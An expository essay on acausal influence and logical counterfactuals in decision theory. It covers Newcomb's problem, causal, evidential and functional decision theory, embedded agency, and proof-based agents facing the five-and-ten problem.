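# Acausal influence and logical time: can an abstract decision affect a world that only approximates it?

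## Predictors, programs and agents that are part of the world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. In an ordinary problem, the choice matters because of what it causes. For example, a student who studies is more likely to pass. Since 1969, philosophers have also argued over cases where somebody predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. Some theorists think the choice also matters in these cases because the prediction depends on it, even though the choice comes later and causes nothing in the past. One name for this supposed dependence is acausal influence.

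Its defenders think of the agent as an abstract computation (or algorithm), a rule that maps inputs to outputs, considered apart from any machine or brain that carries it out. If the agent's brain and the predictor's notes both follow this rule, its output will appear in both. But a real predictor rarely has more than a rough model of the rule, and it isn't obvious that a human brain follows any exact rule.

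*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a version of the problem in which a great-grandfather, long dead, left two boxes in the attic for his heir to open on her eighteenth birthday. One is transparent and holds $1,000. He put $1,000,000 in the other, which is opaque, if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose he used a rough model of her character, and that predictions of this kind are right about 80% of the time. The heir is now choosing, and the contents of the boxes will not change. Should she leave the $1,000 behind?

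### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The attic is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes that he spoke only of "enormous confidence" in it, and that both of his boxes were opaque. Later writers made one box transparent and added numbers. The payoffs are these:

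| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) also describes a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin, in separate rooms and unable to communicate, must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

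The four sums match the four in the table, and not by coincidence. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two puzzles are the same problem. Defecting corresponds to taking the thousand, and each player gets a million exactly when the other leaves the thousand alone. Each player's choice therefore serves as a prediction of the other's. The prediction need not be made before the choice it predicts, or be anyone's belief. For Lewis, the essential condition is that the agent's act has no causal effect on whether the million arrives.

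Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should rate each option by what it would bring about. One way to write this down, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits to Robert Stalnaker, is

EU(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would hold) × U(A and S),

where A is the act, the sum runs over the possible states S of the world, P is probability and U is the worth of the result. Taking one box doesn't cause the opaque box to be full, so the probability that it is full is some number p whichever act the agent considers. One box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth that plus $1,000. The value of p makes no difference. The agent takes both boxes, and by the same reasoning she defects against her twin, since her defection can't reach into the other room.

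Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should prefer the option she would be happiest to learn she had taken. Its formula differs from the causal one only in replacing the causal probability with the ordinary conditional probability P(S given A). With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the agent takes one box. She also cooperates with her twin, because her cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. For the heir in the attic, the figures are $800,000 and $201,000, and the answer is the same.

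The predictor can be much less accurate than the great-grandfather, and the evidential calculation will still favor taking one box. Let q be the predictor's accuracy, the same for both choices. Taking one box has the higher evidential expected value when q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, that is, when q is above 0.5005. Lewis worked out this threshold to show that the two conceptions of rationality recommend different choices even when the predictor does barely better than chance. He himself would take both boxes however accurate the predictor was.

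The dispute remains unsettled. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% chose two boxes, 21% chose one and the rest gave some other answer. People who favour one box point out that they end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor has rewarded irrational people by offering them better options, and that a one-boxer facing a full box still gives up $1,000. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both to get more money, whatever she saw. Some causal decision theorists grant that it would be wise to train oneself beforehand to take one box, but still maintain that taking one box is irrational.

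That reply is harder to accept in the case of perfect copies. Carlsmith imagines two copies of one deterministic program that receive identical inputs. Each can cooperate by sending the other a million dollars or defect by keeping a thousand. Unless one malfunctions, they will do the same thing. A causal agent who is 99% sure that her copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000 (a 1% chance of a million) and defecting at $11,000. But if she cooperates, her copy does too and she gets a million, so she has no good reason to expect $10,000 from cooperating.

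Evidential decision theory also has a problem case, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who enjoys smoking and follows evidential decision theory will give it up, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing for her health. On refined versions of the theory she smokes, but she also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory on which she smokes and takes one box, and reasoning from causation or correlation alone doesn't give both results. They propose functional decision theory, on which an agent asks what would follow if her decision function gave a different output.

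### Function, program and process

The phrase "her decision function" could refer to three different things. The sum 6288 + 1048 = 7336, an example Yudkowsky and Soares use, can illustrate the difference.

Addition is a mathematical function. It pairs every two numbers with exactly one result, and it pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336. It has no location and takes no time. A program is a list of steps for finding the result. One program adds the columns from right to left and carries the one. Another starts at 6288 and counts up 1048 times. They are different programs for the same function. A process is what physically happens when a machine or a person runs a program, such as current flowing through a particular calculator in Paris or a clerk in Tokyo working with a pencil. Processes can go wrong. A cosmic ray may strike the calculator and make it display 7337, but the sum is still 7336.

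An agent's decision function, likewise, pairs each set of beliefs and goals with an act. The program is whatever procedure she uses to deliberate, and the process is the activity of her brain. The physical side is also called the substrate, a term that covers any process that carries out or models a computation, including a predictor's notes. Lewis already allowed a wide range of substrates, listing a scale model, bits in a computer, beads on an abacus and marks on paper as possible replicas of an agent.

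Two working calculators of different design, on opposite sides of the globe, will give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good predictor and the agent it predicts agree in much the same way, though they take no position on whether functions exist as objects in their own right.

The comparison overstates what most predictors do. Anyone can tell that 6288 + 1048 is even without adding them, because both numbers are even. A great-grandfather who needs to predict only whether his heir will take one box or two might likewise use a shortcut, such as a hunch about teenagers. If he were right, that would show that his method and her decision agreed on this occasion, but not that he had her program, or even her function, in his head.

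### Agents inside the world

The payoff table also implicitly assumes that the agent could be in either of its two rows while the rest of the world stayed the same, which is how the problem looks to someone outside it.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, bring this out with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, Alexei isn't in it, and he can hold the whole of it in his mind. To choose well he compares what the game would do for each sequence of presses and picks the best. Emmy is playing real life. She is an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of such an agent:

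- It has no well-defined channels for input and output.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a full model of that environment.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

Emmy can't do what Alexei does, because she has no function from actions to results on which she can try different inputs. She is part of the world, and the one action she takes is a fact about that world. To ask what would have happened had she taken another, she has to imagine a world in which she, a physical object with a definite makeup, behaves differently from the way that object behaves.

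Consider a formal description of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 requires dividing by zero.

An agent that decides by searching for proofs can take the $5 instead of the $10. Suppose it searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. If such a proof exists, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So if the statement is provable, it is true. The agent can prove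 this too, and Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and given enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5.

A little uncertainty doesn't reliably solve this problem. An agent might believe it would turn right instead of left only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, and then avoid turning right because agents with scrambled circuits fare badly. People take the $10 without trouble, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet knows how to formalise.

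### Supposing the impossible

The problem is worse if we think of the agent as a function. A stray particle could have made the calculator in Paris display 7337, but 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. Similarly, the heir's hand might have slipped, but if her decision function yields "both boxes" on a given input, it does so in every possible world. The conditional "If the function had yielded 'one box' on that input, the opaque box would have been full" is therefore a counterpossible, which means its "if" part is logically impossible.

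The standard account of such conditionals, due to Stalnaker and Lewis, doesn't help here. On that account, a conditional is true if the "then" part holds in the nearest possible worlds where the "if" part holds. When the "if" part is impossible there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true by default. Many philosophers find this unsatisfactory. Bjerring, in *On Counterpossibles*, gives the example of Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had squared it, the mathematicians of his day would have been surprised, and false that sick children in the mountains of Afghanistan would have been thrilled, but the standard account makes both true. The heir can't base a decision on this account, because if her function in fact yields "both", then "had it yielded 'one box', the opaque box would have been full" is true, and so is the same sentence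 with "empty" in place of "full".

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossibles, and call this their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They are reassured that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its being false may well be impossible. This reassurance is limited because nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, and that ignorance may be what keeps the reasoning sensible. An agent that can work out its own output is less able to rely on such ignorance.

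The agent may not need to suppose anything impossible. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, suggests that she suppose only that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which might have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different function. They answered that she must then also imagine every predictor of her actual function forecasting as if that function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition. Their answer seems right for a predictor who had her actual function, but less clearly right for a great-grandfather who would have formed a different impression of a different girl.

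The attic raises three questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others. The first is whether the heir chooses her output in any proper sense if her decision function already fixes it for her situation. A causal decision theorist can say yes and still take both boxes. The second is whether her choice, if she does make one, can matter to what is in the box without causing anything there. Here some writers appeal to "logical time", an informal ordering of computations by which ones depend on which. The third is whether a choice that would matter to a perfect copy of her reasoning still matters when the old man had only a rough impression that fails one time in five. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that the control should drop off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they leave open how that would work.

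## How a fixed computation can have a choice

If the heir is an abstract computation, a short argument seems to show that she has nothing to decide when she reaches the attic:

1. Her decision function is a definite rule, and her situation is a definite input.
2. The output follows logically from the rule and the input, just as 7336 follows from adding 6288 and 1048.
3. Nobody can do what is logically impossible.
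4. So if the output is "both boxes", she could never have taken one, and she had no choice.

This is a more serious problem than the old worry about physical determinism. Even if physics is deterministic, she takes one box in some possible world with a slightly different past, but there is no possible world in which her function gives a different output for the same input.

One can accept the first two premises and still deny the conclusion. The rule determines her output, but it does so through her deliberation. She lists the acts open to her, works out what each would lead to, and picks the one she likes best. If this comparison had no effect on the output, the argument would be right and she might as well not bother, but the comparison produces the output. On this view, her options are the acts she considers before her output is settled.

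In the free will debate, compatibilists think that choice and determinism can coexist, so "computational compatibilism" is a fair description of this view, though it isn't the name of an established school. The view fits programs better than functions, because only a program has steps in which it could weigh options. Saying that a function chooses should therefore mean that some program chooses while computing it.

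One objection is that a light switch also turns inputs into outputs, and nobody thinks it chooses. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2002) describes a deterministic mechanism that picks among alternatives, which come from a theory that leaves the agent's own act open. Unlike a switch, the agent goes through a stage where it has identified its options but hasn't yet picked one, and it can inspect that stage.

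A sceptic could accept all of this and object that McCarthy has explained only why the heir feels free, and that she still couldn't have done otherwise. That objection may be serious for questions of blame, but decision theory requires only that the heir can reason from "suppose I take both" and "suppose I take one" to different results, and that those results affect what she does. However, one of the two suppositions is logically impossible, and reasoning from an impossibility can prove anything. Can a program reason from both suppositions without reaching arbitrary conclusions?

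### Controlling a program that has no inputs

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov tried to answer this by describing such a program. Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010) describes a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent. The world is a program that takes no inputs, runs the agent's program as a part of itself, and returns a number, the payoff. The agent has the source code of both programs. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to determine whether the opaque box is filled and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. The agent outputs 1 to take one box or 2 to take both.

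The agent searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent outputs a, the world outputs u". When the search ends, it finds the largest u among the statements it has proved and outputs the a that goes with it. Here there are two easy proofs, and neither requires looking inside the agent:

- If the agent outputs 1, the world outputs 1,000,000.
- If the agent outputs 2, the world outputs 1,000.

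So the agent outputs 1.

In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) uses a variant of the problem to show that an agent's decision can affect the world even where the world's code does not visibly run the agent's program, so the program is not simply an input to the world. In this variant, the predictor runs a different program, agent2, which provably gives the same output as the agent but need not resemble it in any other way. An agent that scanned the world for copies of its own code would find only the place where it opens the boxes. It would treat the prediction as beyond its control and take both boxes. The proof-searching agent instead works out that agent2's output must equal its own, and that the million depends on it. Nesov thinks the agent should find out for itself what depends on its decision, rather than be given a list, because finding these dependencies is most of the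 work of making the decision.

Nesov built on Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy it would have judged best before learning certain facts. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) had already described the "computational consequences" of a choice. If a program S returns Y instead of Z on some input, then every program that calls S on that input receives Y, and further differences may follow.

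According to Nesov, the agent can control an output that its code has already determined because it can make a statement about its own decision true. The agent usually can't work out in advance whether "the agent outputs 1" is true, but once it has made the statement true, it can infer things that it couldn't have inferred before, including what the world outputs. Nesov calls a pair of conditionals like the two above a "moral argument" for an act, meaning a proof that the agent's program responds to by performing the act. One conditional in the pair always has a false "if" part and is true only by default. The other has a true "if" part, and by acting on it the agent decides what the world program returns.

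The conditionals that are true by default don't cause trouble if the agent's axioms prove only truths. Suppose the agent is going to output 1. Then "if the agent outputs 2, the world outputs a trillion" is true by default. If the agent proved this statement, a trillion would be the largest payoff on its list, so it would output 2. The world would then return 1,000, and the proved statement would be false. Since the axioms prove only truths, the agent never finds that proof.

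The same reasoning keeps the agent from learning its own decision too soon. If it proved early on that it would output 1, it could prove that outputting 2 leads to any sum you like, and it would then output 2. So it can't prove what it will do, except perhaps at the very end of its search. Nesov wrote in a follow-up, *Notion of preference in ambient control*, that the agent's action is provably one of the available actions, but the agent can't prove which.

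This helps the compatibilist, because the agent knows all of its own code, contains no randomness, and still has several options that it can't rule out. An observer with stronger axioms or more time could rule them out, so what the agent "could" do depends on who is reasoning about it. The heir's options would therefore be hers in a sense in which they aren't her great-grandfather's.

Slepnev also noted that the result explains only an agent's suppositions about itself, and that an agent reasoning about another agent this way would "fail miserably". A reader of his post pointed out a further gap. An agent that proves that output 1 gives 5 and output 2 gives 1,000 will output 2 and get 1,000. But nothing in the argument shows that it would have got 5 if it had output 1, or gives that claim a meaning beyond the fact that the search found a proof.

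### Taking the $5, step by step

The five-and-ten problem arises from that gap. The earlier agent, which took a $5 bill and left a $10 bill, was somewhat rigged because it looked for a proof of one particular statement and took the $5 if it found one. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, studies a fairer agent. For each bill, this agent goes through the possible payoffs in some order and records the first one it can prove. Then it takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. To keep the search from running forever, Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof of a given statement exists.

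Suppose the agent knows its own search order, and for the $10 bill it checks a payoff of 0 before any other. It can then reason as follows:

1. The world's code shows that taking the $5 gives 5.
2. Suppose there is a proof that I take the $5.
3. Then there is a proof that I don't take the $10.
4. From that, ordinary logic gives a proof of "if I take the $10, I get 0".
5. I check 0 first, so I record 0 for the $10. I record 5 for the $5.
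6. Five is more than zero, so I take the $5.

Steps 2 to 6 prove that if there is a proof that the agent takes the $5, then it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, as in the earlier example, there is then a proof that the agent takes the $5. So the supposition in step 2 was correct, and the agent takes the smaller bill.

The weak point is step 5, where the agent relies on knowing its search order. Without that knowledge, the same steps with the bills swapped would "prove" that the agent takes the $10. The two conclusions can't both be provable if the axioms are consistent. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoided this particular trap because it kept the largest payoff it could prove for an act, whereas this agent uses the first one it proves.

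The agent proves only true statements, including "if I take the $10, I get 0". People call the proof of that statement spurious because the agent leaves the $10 on the basis of the statement, which is true only because the agent leaves the $10.

Checking the proofs more carefully does not help. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid, and follows its advice. He then uses Löb's theorem again to construct a valid proof that taking the $5 is best. An agent can also find such a proof by accident. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A non-spurious proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it needs only the fact that the agent never takes the $10. An agent that tries shorter proofs first may therefore find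 the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payout of $0, taking the $5 would be the right choice, but the agent would still make it because of the spurious proof.

The example shows that the compatibilist reply, as first stated, sets too weak a condition for choice. The agent considers the $10, and its deliberation determines what it takes, but something has still gone wrong. In a real choice, the agent's view of each option must be related to what that option would lead to, and nobody has yet said what that relation is when the option is impossible.

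### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov came up with a somewhat strange repair, and Slepnev (2011) built it into an agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent first checks, for each act, whether its axioms prove that it won't perform that act. If they do, it performs the act immediately.

Any such proof would prove a falsehood. So if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent goes on to the ordinary search without ever carrying out its threat. This blocks the spurious argument above, which required a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10.

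Slepnev shows that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000. If it could also prove that taking one box yields $42, the two results would imply that it doesn't take one box. But the rule makes it take one box as soon as it proves that it won't, so its axioms would have proved something false. Sound axioms therefore give exactly one payoff for each act. The agent compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,000 for two, and takes one.

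The rule makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying, and adds that it isn't clear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also works poorly for agents that reason with probabilities. The natural version is "perform any act to which you give probability zero", but in at least one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. The agent also relies on an oracle, which no physical machine could have.

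The rule stops the agent from proving contradictory things about its options, but it doesn't make the agent imagine them correctly. When the agent imagines performing an act that it doesn't in fact perform, it always imagines a world in which there is a "proof" that it won't, and it acts to defy the proof. Suppose act 1 gives the best outcome, unless there is a proof that the agent won't do it, in which case it gives the worst. Act 2 gives something in between. In reality there is no such proof, so act 1 seems to be the right choice. But the agent can imagine performing act 1 only in defiance of a proof, so it concludes that act 1 gives the worst outcome and chooses act 2.

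Still, playing chicken may be hard to do without. Benson-Tilsen proves that for his class of agents, only one kind of search order guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are. The agent must first check, for every act, whether it can prove that the act yields the highest possible payoff. This amounts to playing chicken, because if the agent could prove that it won't perform some act, it could also prove that the act yields the highest payoff, and it would then perform that act.

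*Embedded Agency* describes a similar rule, called epsilon-exploration, for agents that learn from experience. The agent occasionally does something other than what it thinks best, at moments it can't predict, and sees what happens. It eventually learns this way that the $10 bill is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant show how exploration can fail with the example of an applicant for a security guard job, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If she steals only on rare, random impulses, it might go well for her, since the interviewer can't foresee the theft and may forgive a one-off. Exploration therefore doesn't teach her that she wouldn't get the job if she stole habitually, which is what she needs to know.

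### Machines that defy predictions

An agent that plays chicken does the opposite of whatever its own axioms predict. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael discusses counterpredictive devices, which act contrary to any prediction of their behaviour that they receive from outside. Even a simple lamp can be such a device if it is wired to stay off when someone types in "on" and to light up when someone types in "off".

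Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the position and motion of every particle in a deterministic universe and can calculate the whole future. If it has to type its prediction into the lamp, whatever it types will be wrong, even though the lamp is deterministic. Where does the calculation fail?

The prediction typed in is one of the things that determine what the lamp does. The intelligence may know exactly how the lamp will respond to each message, and a second observer who keeps quiet can predict the whole episode. But no message of the required kind can be true. Likewise, Demski and Garrabrant say that if an agent resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells her, the predictor either isn't accurate or doesn't share its prediction with her.

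This somewhat weakens the argument at the start of the section. The heir's output can be fixed without it being true that someone could always tell her what it is and be right. Her great-grandfather can predict her only because he keeps his prediction in a closed box. But the case doesn't show much more than that. The lamp makes every prediction it receives false, yet it doesn't choose any more than an ordinary light switch does. And an heir who would go along with an announced prediction seems no less able to choose than one who would rebel.

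### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Some people instead conclude from cases like these that problems with perfect predictors are incoherent and can be ignored. An anonymous correspondent raised this objection with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and their published exchange contains his most direct statement on what a choice is. Soares agrees that such problems have inconsistent branches but says that every decision problem does. In a deterministic world with a deterministic agent, all the options but one are inconsistent with a full description of the facts.

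Soares thinks deciding works this way. You write a program that goes through the available acts, models the result of each, and returns the act with the best result. Writing it this way makes it contradictory for the program to return a worse act. He compares it to tax software, which a programmer writes so that the only consistent way for current to flow through the transistors is one that completes the tax return.

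He illustrates this with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will strike the agent's brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she'll need a $1,000 hospital visit. The problem also stipulates that she knows she'll take the $100 if and only if the ray has struck. An agent who follows evidential decision theory reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had been struck and had lost $900 overall, so she takes the $1, which makes the stipulation true. An agent who follows causal decision theory takes the $100 even when no ray has struck, which makes the stipulation false. She can't be put in the situation the problem describes because her way of deciding rules it out, as does functional decision theory.

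I think this is the best answer to the fourth step of the opening argument, though the five-and-ten problem shows how much it leaves open. The agent that takes the $5 has also made an outcome inconsistent, but that outcome was the good one. Any decision, good or bad, makes outcomes inconsistent, and to decide well the agent also has to imagine correctly what would follow from acts it won't perform.

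Soares says the question is "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine". In his example, Death has predicted whether an agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting for her there. An agent in Damascus who follows causal decision theory knows that she can't escape, but she evaluates the trip to Aleppo as though Death's location had nothing to do with her decision, so she imagines escaping. Soares thinks this is the wrong impossibility to imagine, and that she should imagine Death in whichever city she picks. He admits that nobody yet has a general method for finding the right impossibilities, only answers in many simple cases.

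### Doing without impossible worlds

Jessica Taylor prefers to avoid imagining impossibilities, and explains the problem with them in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. Suppose you learn that you are a robot with source code A. You believe you can do X or Y, and you do X. Later you run A on the same observations, and it outputs X. To say that you could have done Y, you seem to need a world in which A outputs Y, but no such world is coherent. Taylor doubts that anyone will ever give a good theory of such worlds, because reasoning about them for long enough leads to a contradiction.

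One of her alternatives is counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if you had done Y. There was only your earlier uncertainty about what you would do, and the conditionals you could establish while you were uncertain. This is more or less the philosophy of the proof-searching agents, and it has the same trouble with spurious proofs. It also makes another agent's decision hard to judge, because someone who already knows that you did X can prove anything about what follows if you did Y.

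Taylor prefers her other alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after every possible series of observations, and one piece of source code can't produce two different policies. If you had been disposed to do Y on seeing that your code was A, your code would have been something else, say B, and you would have seen B. This makes the imagined world coherent, but it also makes what you see at one moment depend on what you would do later. The supposition also changes the past, because the programmers must have written something different.

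A critic in the discussion under her essay objected that those worlds might be very strange. Suppose an agent has faced the two bills many times and learned that going left always pays $10. To consider going right, it has to imagine being a program that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps such programs mostly run in worlds where going right pays $100. The agent might then keep going right, even though it doesn't get $100 in its own world. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises its payoff and goes right anyway, but she agreed that the theory isn't worked out. The critic then found the theory more plausible but still expected it to fail.

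For the heir, "if I had taken one box" would now be about a different but possible girl. It is a separate question whether that girl's good fortune gives the actual heir a reason to leave the $1,000.

### Causal decision theorists on determinism

Causal decision theorists face a version of this problem that doesn't involve computations or predictors. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed offers an agent in a deterministic world two bets on P, the proposition that the past was one that would cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false.

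Causal decision theory seems to tell her to take Bet 1, because she can't affect the past and Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether or not P is true. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Bet 1 can win only if the past made her take Bet 2 and she took Bet 1 anyway.

Many people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would balk at Bet 1, and the replies differ over what to change:

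- Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson, in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2021), keep the counterfactuals but hold that only some of them are relevant to deliberation. Their "selective" causal decision theory builds in that restriction.
- Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Predetermination* (2023), rates an act by how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where the agent performs it and where everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.
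- J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers agents who know in advance how their choices will turn out. He argues that some of the difficulties belong to our theories of what to suppose when we suppose an act, and that causal decision theory isn't to blame for them.
- Melissa Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws of nature as one more predictor, and points out that a causal agent's estimates can shift as she becomes surer of what she is about to do.

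These philosophers can all talk about possible worlds in which the agent does something else, because the past or the laws could have been different. There are no such worlds for the heir considered as a function. A causal decision theorist may take that as a reason to think of her as a person whose brain could have been slightly different, rather than as a function.

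## How one decision can matter wherever the same function is computed

A causal decision theorist can decline to think of the heir as a function. But suppose she is one, and that her great-grandfather was a perfect predictor who had her decision function and correctly computed its output for the situation she now faces in the attic. His prediction and her choice are then results of the same calculation, done decades apart. Does that give her a reason to leave the $1,000 behind?

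### Two calculators and a scribe

When two physical systems compute the same function, both would have behaved differently if the function's output had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation between a system and the function it computes subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are adding 6288 and 1048, both displays depend on the sum, although neither depends on the other.

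Suppose a scribe in Paris watches the calculator and writes down what it shows. Her note depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, though this stretches the term a little, because a display isn't a function.

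Suppose also that both calculators happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other. Even if one factory had painted both, so that a pink calculator in Paris was good evidence of a pink one in Tokyo, repainting the first wouldn't change the second. An agent who follows functional decision theory is supposed to ignore evidence of that kind when she chooses.

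### Setting the output instead of the act

The causal and functional rules can both use a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a set of probabilities P and a graph G, whose arrows show what depends on what. The operation do(X = v) sets the variable X to the value v, recalculates everything the arrows lead to from X, and leaves the rest alone. If V is the worth of the outcome, E is its expected value and x is what the agent has observed, the rules are:

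- Causal: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).
- Functional: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Under the causal rule, the agent sets a variable for what her body does. In the attic case, no causal arrow runs from that variable to the prediction, so she takes both boxes.

Under the functional rule, she sets a variable for the output of her decision function, and arrows run from that variable to both her act and the prediction. She takes one box, because if she sets the variable to "one box", the perfect predictor has foreseen that and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "both", he has foreseen that instead and she gets $1,000.

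The functional rule can mention its own output without circularity because the agent needs only a name for the output in her model, and she can have the name before she knows the value. A theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself.

A causal decision theorist will reply that, whatever is in the box, taking both pays $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison changes the act while keeping the function's output the same, which is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 when the sum is still 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine this. When he considers what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines that her function yields one box too. The world he imagines is possible, but if the box stays empty, the great-grandfather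 must have got the sum wrong, so the predictor in that world is not perfect.

### Why a lesion is not a predictor

The smoking lesion problem shows why the theory needs its graph. Renaming the variables in a Newcomb problem with a 99% accurate predictor gives a smoking lesion problem with the same probabilities, where smoking is worth $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. "Disposed to take both boxes" becomes "has the lesion", "predicted both" becomes "gets cancer", "empty box" becomes "death" and "takes both boxes" becomes "smokes". An evidential agent uses only the probabilities, so she must treat the two problems alike. A causal agent must too, because the renaming doesn't change her graph either.

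In the functional agent's graph, her decision function has an arrow to the prediction, because the predictor computed it, but none to the cancer, because nothing in the disease computes it. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares work out, the lesion determines which of two decision functions she runs, and she can't tell which one she has. Her probability p of having the lesion stays the same whatever output she supposes, so her expected payoff is p × $1,000 higher if she smokes.

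They also give a test that doesn't assume their theory. Before the prediction, a causal agent would sign a contract that binds her to take one box, because signing causes the predictor to expect one box. She would refuse a contract that binds her not to smoke, because it does nothing for her health. The test shows a difference between predictors and lesions, but a causal decision theorist can say that the difference stops mattering once the prediction is made.

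Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the smoking lesion is a contrived problem, because the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a blackmail case instead. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this, and the question is whether she should pay.

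An evidential agent pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying means that she has no termites. A functional agent compares the two outputs of her function. If t is the probability of termites, she loses $1,000,000 with probability t whether she pays or refuses. Otherwise, she loses $1,000 if she pays and nothing if she refuses. Her output affects in which cases the letter comes, but not whether she has termites, so she refuses.

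### The argument in steps

The case for acausal influence can now be set out in full, as the agent might put it to herself:

1. My decision is the output of a function, f, for my situation, x.
2. The predictor, or my twin, also computes f for x, without error.
3. A function has only one output for each input, so the prediction matches my decision whatever I decide.
4. I settle what f's output for x is by deliberating.
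5. If that output were different, it would be different everywhere that something computes f for x, and whatever doesn't depend on it would stay the same.
6. I should judge each option by everything that would be different if I chose it.
7. So I should count every place where something computes f for x.

The first premise is plainly true of a program. Whether it is true of a person depends on whether a brain carries out a definite algorithm, which is a separate problem.

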